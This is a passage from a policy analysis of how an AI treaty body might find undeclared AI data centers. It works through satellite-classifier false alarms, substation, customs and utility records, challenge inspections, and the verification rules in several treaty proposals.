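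Ordinary commercial secrecy also explains some of the gap. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers who operate for as long as they can through opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, still identified more than 500 planned US sites.

Ownership records support this reading. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are counted in the Chinese total, and most of the others belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be about 5% of all chips, far less than the 54% of computing power that Epoch AI has not located.

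A million chips at one site would draw about a gigawatt, making it one of the largest sites in the world and hard to overlook. They would be much harder to find if they were spread over many sites. Some chips are certainly outside the normal records, such as those smuggled into China, and a chip with a known owner could also be in an undeclared building. Most of the missing 54% is unexamined, and nobody can say exactly how much of it is hidden.

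For the same reasons, 46% is not the chance that a search would find an undeclared site. Finding sites that somebody had already mentioned is weak evidence that a search would find one its owner never announced.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a treaty body runs a classifier over images of 100,000 large buildings, after removing all the declared data centers. Twenty of the buildings are undeclared AI data centers. The program recognizes 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

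- Undeclared data centers flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18.
- Other buildings flagged: 99,980 × 0.01 = about 1,000.
- Share of flagged buildings that are undeclared data centers: 18 ÷ 1,018 = 1.8%.

The program classifies 99% of the buildings correctly, but more than 98% of its alarms are false because ordinary buildings far outnumber undeclared data centers. If there were only two undeclared sites, the number of false alarms would hardly change, and the share of correct alarms would fall to about 0.2%.

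People who search for other types of site have the same difficulty. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) describes a worldwide map of commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines based on satellite images. Making the map required a second model to filter out false alarms, and the paper notes that turning raw results into usable data takes considerable labor. Solar panels and wind turbines are more distinctive than data halls, so a search for data centers would probably need at least as much checking.

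The workload should fall after the first search. Analysts can keep a list of checked buildings and look again only if the outside changes. They can also concentrate on new construction, which cuts the number of candidates before anyone examines cooling units. If 3,000 of the 100,000 buildings were new or enlarged in a given year, the same 1% error rate would produce about 30 false alarms. But this only works if analysts also compare pictures of existing buildings, since a reused factory like the one at Colossus would not appear among the new ones. The classifier may also be unable to identify a data center until the cooling plant arrives.

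### How other records narrow the search

New substations can narrow the search because their locations are fixed. If utilities in a country of 300,000 km² had built 200 large substations in the past three years, the areas within 5 km of them would cover at most about 15,700 km² (200 × 78.5 km²), or about 5% of the country. Analysts could start there and buy high-resolution images of a much smaller area. They would miss sites that generate their own power or use an older substation.

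A customs record usually gives a port, a date and a receiver. Wasil and colleagues propose comparing imports with the needs of declared facilities and looking into any unexplained surge of AI chips or other critical parts into one region. Transformer imports could be checked the same way. If a region imported 1,500 MVA of transformers and its declared data centers needed 500 MVA, analysts would look for the users of the other 1,000 MVA, though most of them might be ordinary grid projects. As a precedent for following up individual shipments, Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a US State Department program. Its staff check some arms exports before licensing and again after delivery to confirm that the buyer is genuine and keeps to the conditions of sale.

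An equipment order can be even more specific if it includes the delivery address, although buyers often reserve transformers before they have chosen a site. Transformer and customs records would reveal only some of the sites that an agreement might cover. A single 100 MVA transformer can supply about 95 MW, so a site of 10 or 20 MW would not need a large power transformer. Customs records could reveal sites as small as about 10 MW, but they would also include many transformers meant for factories.

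Utility records can help find a data center because its electricity use is nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this pattern doesn't identify an AI data center, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have it too. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. But a building that looks like a warehouse and uses 10 MW day and night would be worth a visit.

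The 1,018 flagged buildings can illustrate the value of combining records. Suppose that 90% of the data centers among them have a new substation nearby, compared with 5% of the other buildings, and that analysts can find a matching order or customs record for half of the data centers and 1% of the others. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the clues as independent.

| Evidence | Undeclared data centers | Other buildings | Share that are data centers |
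|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Also near a new substation | about 16 | 50 | about 24% |
| Also matched to an equipment record | about 8 | 0 or 1 | about 94% |

Inspectors could start with the eight or nine buildings that have all three clues. They should then check the rest, because 10 of the 18 undeclared data centers among the flagged buildings would be missing at least one of the other clues.

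Real results would probably be worse than the table suggests, because the buildings a classifier mistakes for AI data centers are likely to be those that most resemble them, and many of those will also have a new substation and orders for chillers. Ordinary data centers are the hardest case. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI. That share has surely fallen since, but many sites still have the same cooling plant and no AI chips, and pictures of the outside can't reliably distinguish them from AI data centers.

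### How an inspection settles a case

An inspector inside a building can usually tell quickly whether it is an undeclared data center. A warehouse or factory is obvious at once, and in a data center the inspector can examine the processors and compare their serial numbers with the declared stock. Wasil and colleagues describe routine visits to declared sites and challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. They take the idea of challenge inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the global ban on those weapons.

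The number of inspections is likely to be small. New START, the expired nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 a year. At that rate, visiting all 1,018 flagged buildings would take more than 56 years. Visiting the 66 near a new substation would take less than four years, and the eight or nine with a matching equipment record about six months. An inspection program of that size therefore could not rely on a classifier alone to choose sites, but it might work if the classifier were combined with trade and grid records.

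Inspectors may not need to know the exact building in advance. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, an inspection area could cover up to 1,000 km². A similar rule for data centers would help if a customs record pointed to an industrial district but not to an address. The host government might find such a broad inspection right hard to accept.

Governments may also refuse access for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart point out that some data centers run classified networks, so a refusal would raise suspicion without proving anything. A treaty could reduce this problem by limiting what inspectors may see. Inspectors need to find out whether AI chips are present, which takes much less access than working out what the computers are doing.

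An inspection that finds nothing is also useful, because analysts can remove the building from the list. It would help them measure the false alarm rate, which nobody seems to have published for any data center classifier.

### What the treaty proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, and five include monitoring of power use. They list no method of finding hidden facilities for the two proposals without satellite surveillance. The proposals by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues are the most relevant here.

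| | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Visible and infrared, to find undeclared sites | As one of several supporting methods | Satellite and aerial |
| Trade | Customs data on chips and other critical parts | Tracking of chips from the factory onward | Tracking of chip production |
| Suppliers | Banks report unusual purchases, inspectors visit chip factories | Monitoring of chip factories and their key machines | Public statements and private documents from component makers |
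| Declarations | Registry of chip locations | Registry of chips and the data centers that house them | Registry of chips and reports on their use |

All three focus mostly on chips. Scher and Thiergart defend this choice by arguing that chips are what an agreement would regulate, that fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, and that a rule for all data centers would cover many sites with no AI chips. These are good reasons to track chips first. But chips arrive at the end of construction, so a chip registry gives little or no warning of a new building.

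Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data center construction, but their discussion does not specify a notice period. Wasil and colleagues want early warning and include the construction of unauthorized data centers among the violations to detect, but their ten methods do not include notice of construction. The dispute over Fordow showed that the deadline for giving notice matters a great deal.

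None of the three proposals appears to set out a reporting rule for transformers or cooling plant. Wasil and colleagues mention cooling units only as something that might be visible in satellite images. Baker and colleagues would use information from component suppliers, which could include the makers of transformers and cooling plant. A working rule would need to specify the smallest unit that must be reported, who reports it, and whether the report is due when the buyer orders the equipment, chooses a site, or takes delivery. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that the equipment went to the reported site.

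The paperwork for transformers looks manageable. Christoffersen's estimate of world demand in 2025 equals about 26,700 units of 100 MVA. The number of transformers at or above that rating must be lower, because some are larger and much of the total consists of smaller ones. Cooling plant is harder to cover. A 10 MW site would need only about six chillers like those at Colossus 2, and a hospital could just as well order six. A rule that covered only large orders would exclude most of these unrelated purchases, but it would miss the small sites that satellites also miss.

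Governments could do some of this without a treaty. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing. These agencies would have better images than the public and possibly access to foreign records, but they would still face the false alarms.

Notice of construction would reduce those false alarms, even though a party with something to hide might not give it. If every party reported its data centers before breaking ground, analysts could match the reports to the cleared land and new substations they saw. The 30 or so false alarms a year among new buildings would then be mostly factories, warehouses and other projects that building permits or a short visit could explain. A large building with chillers, a new substation and no report would be the obvious place to inspect first.
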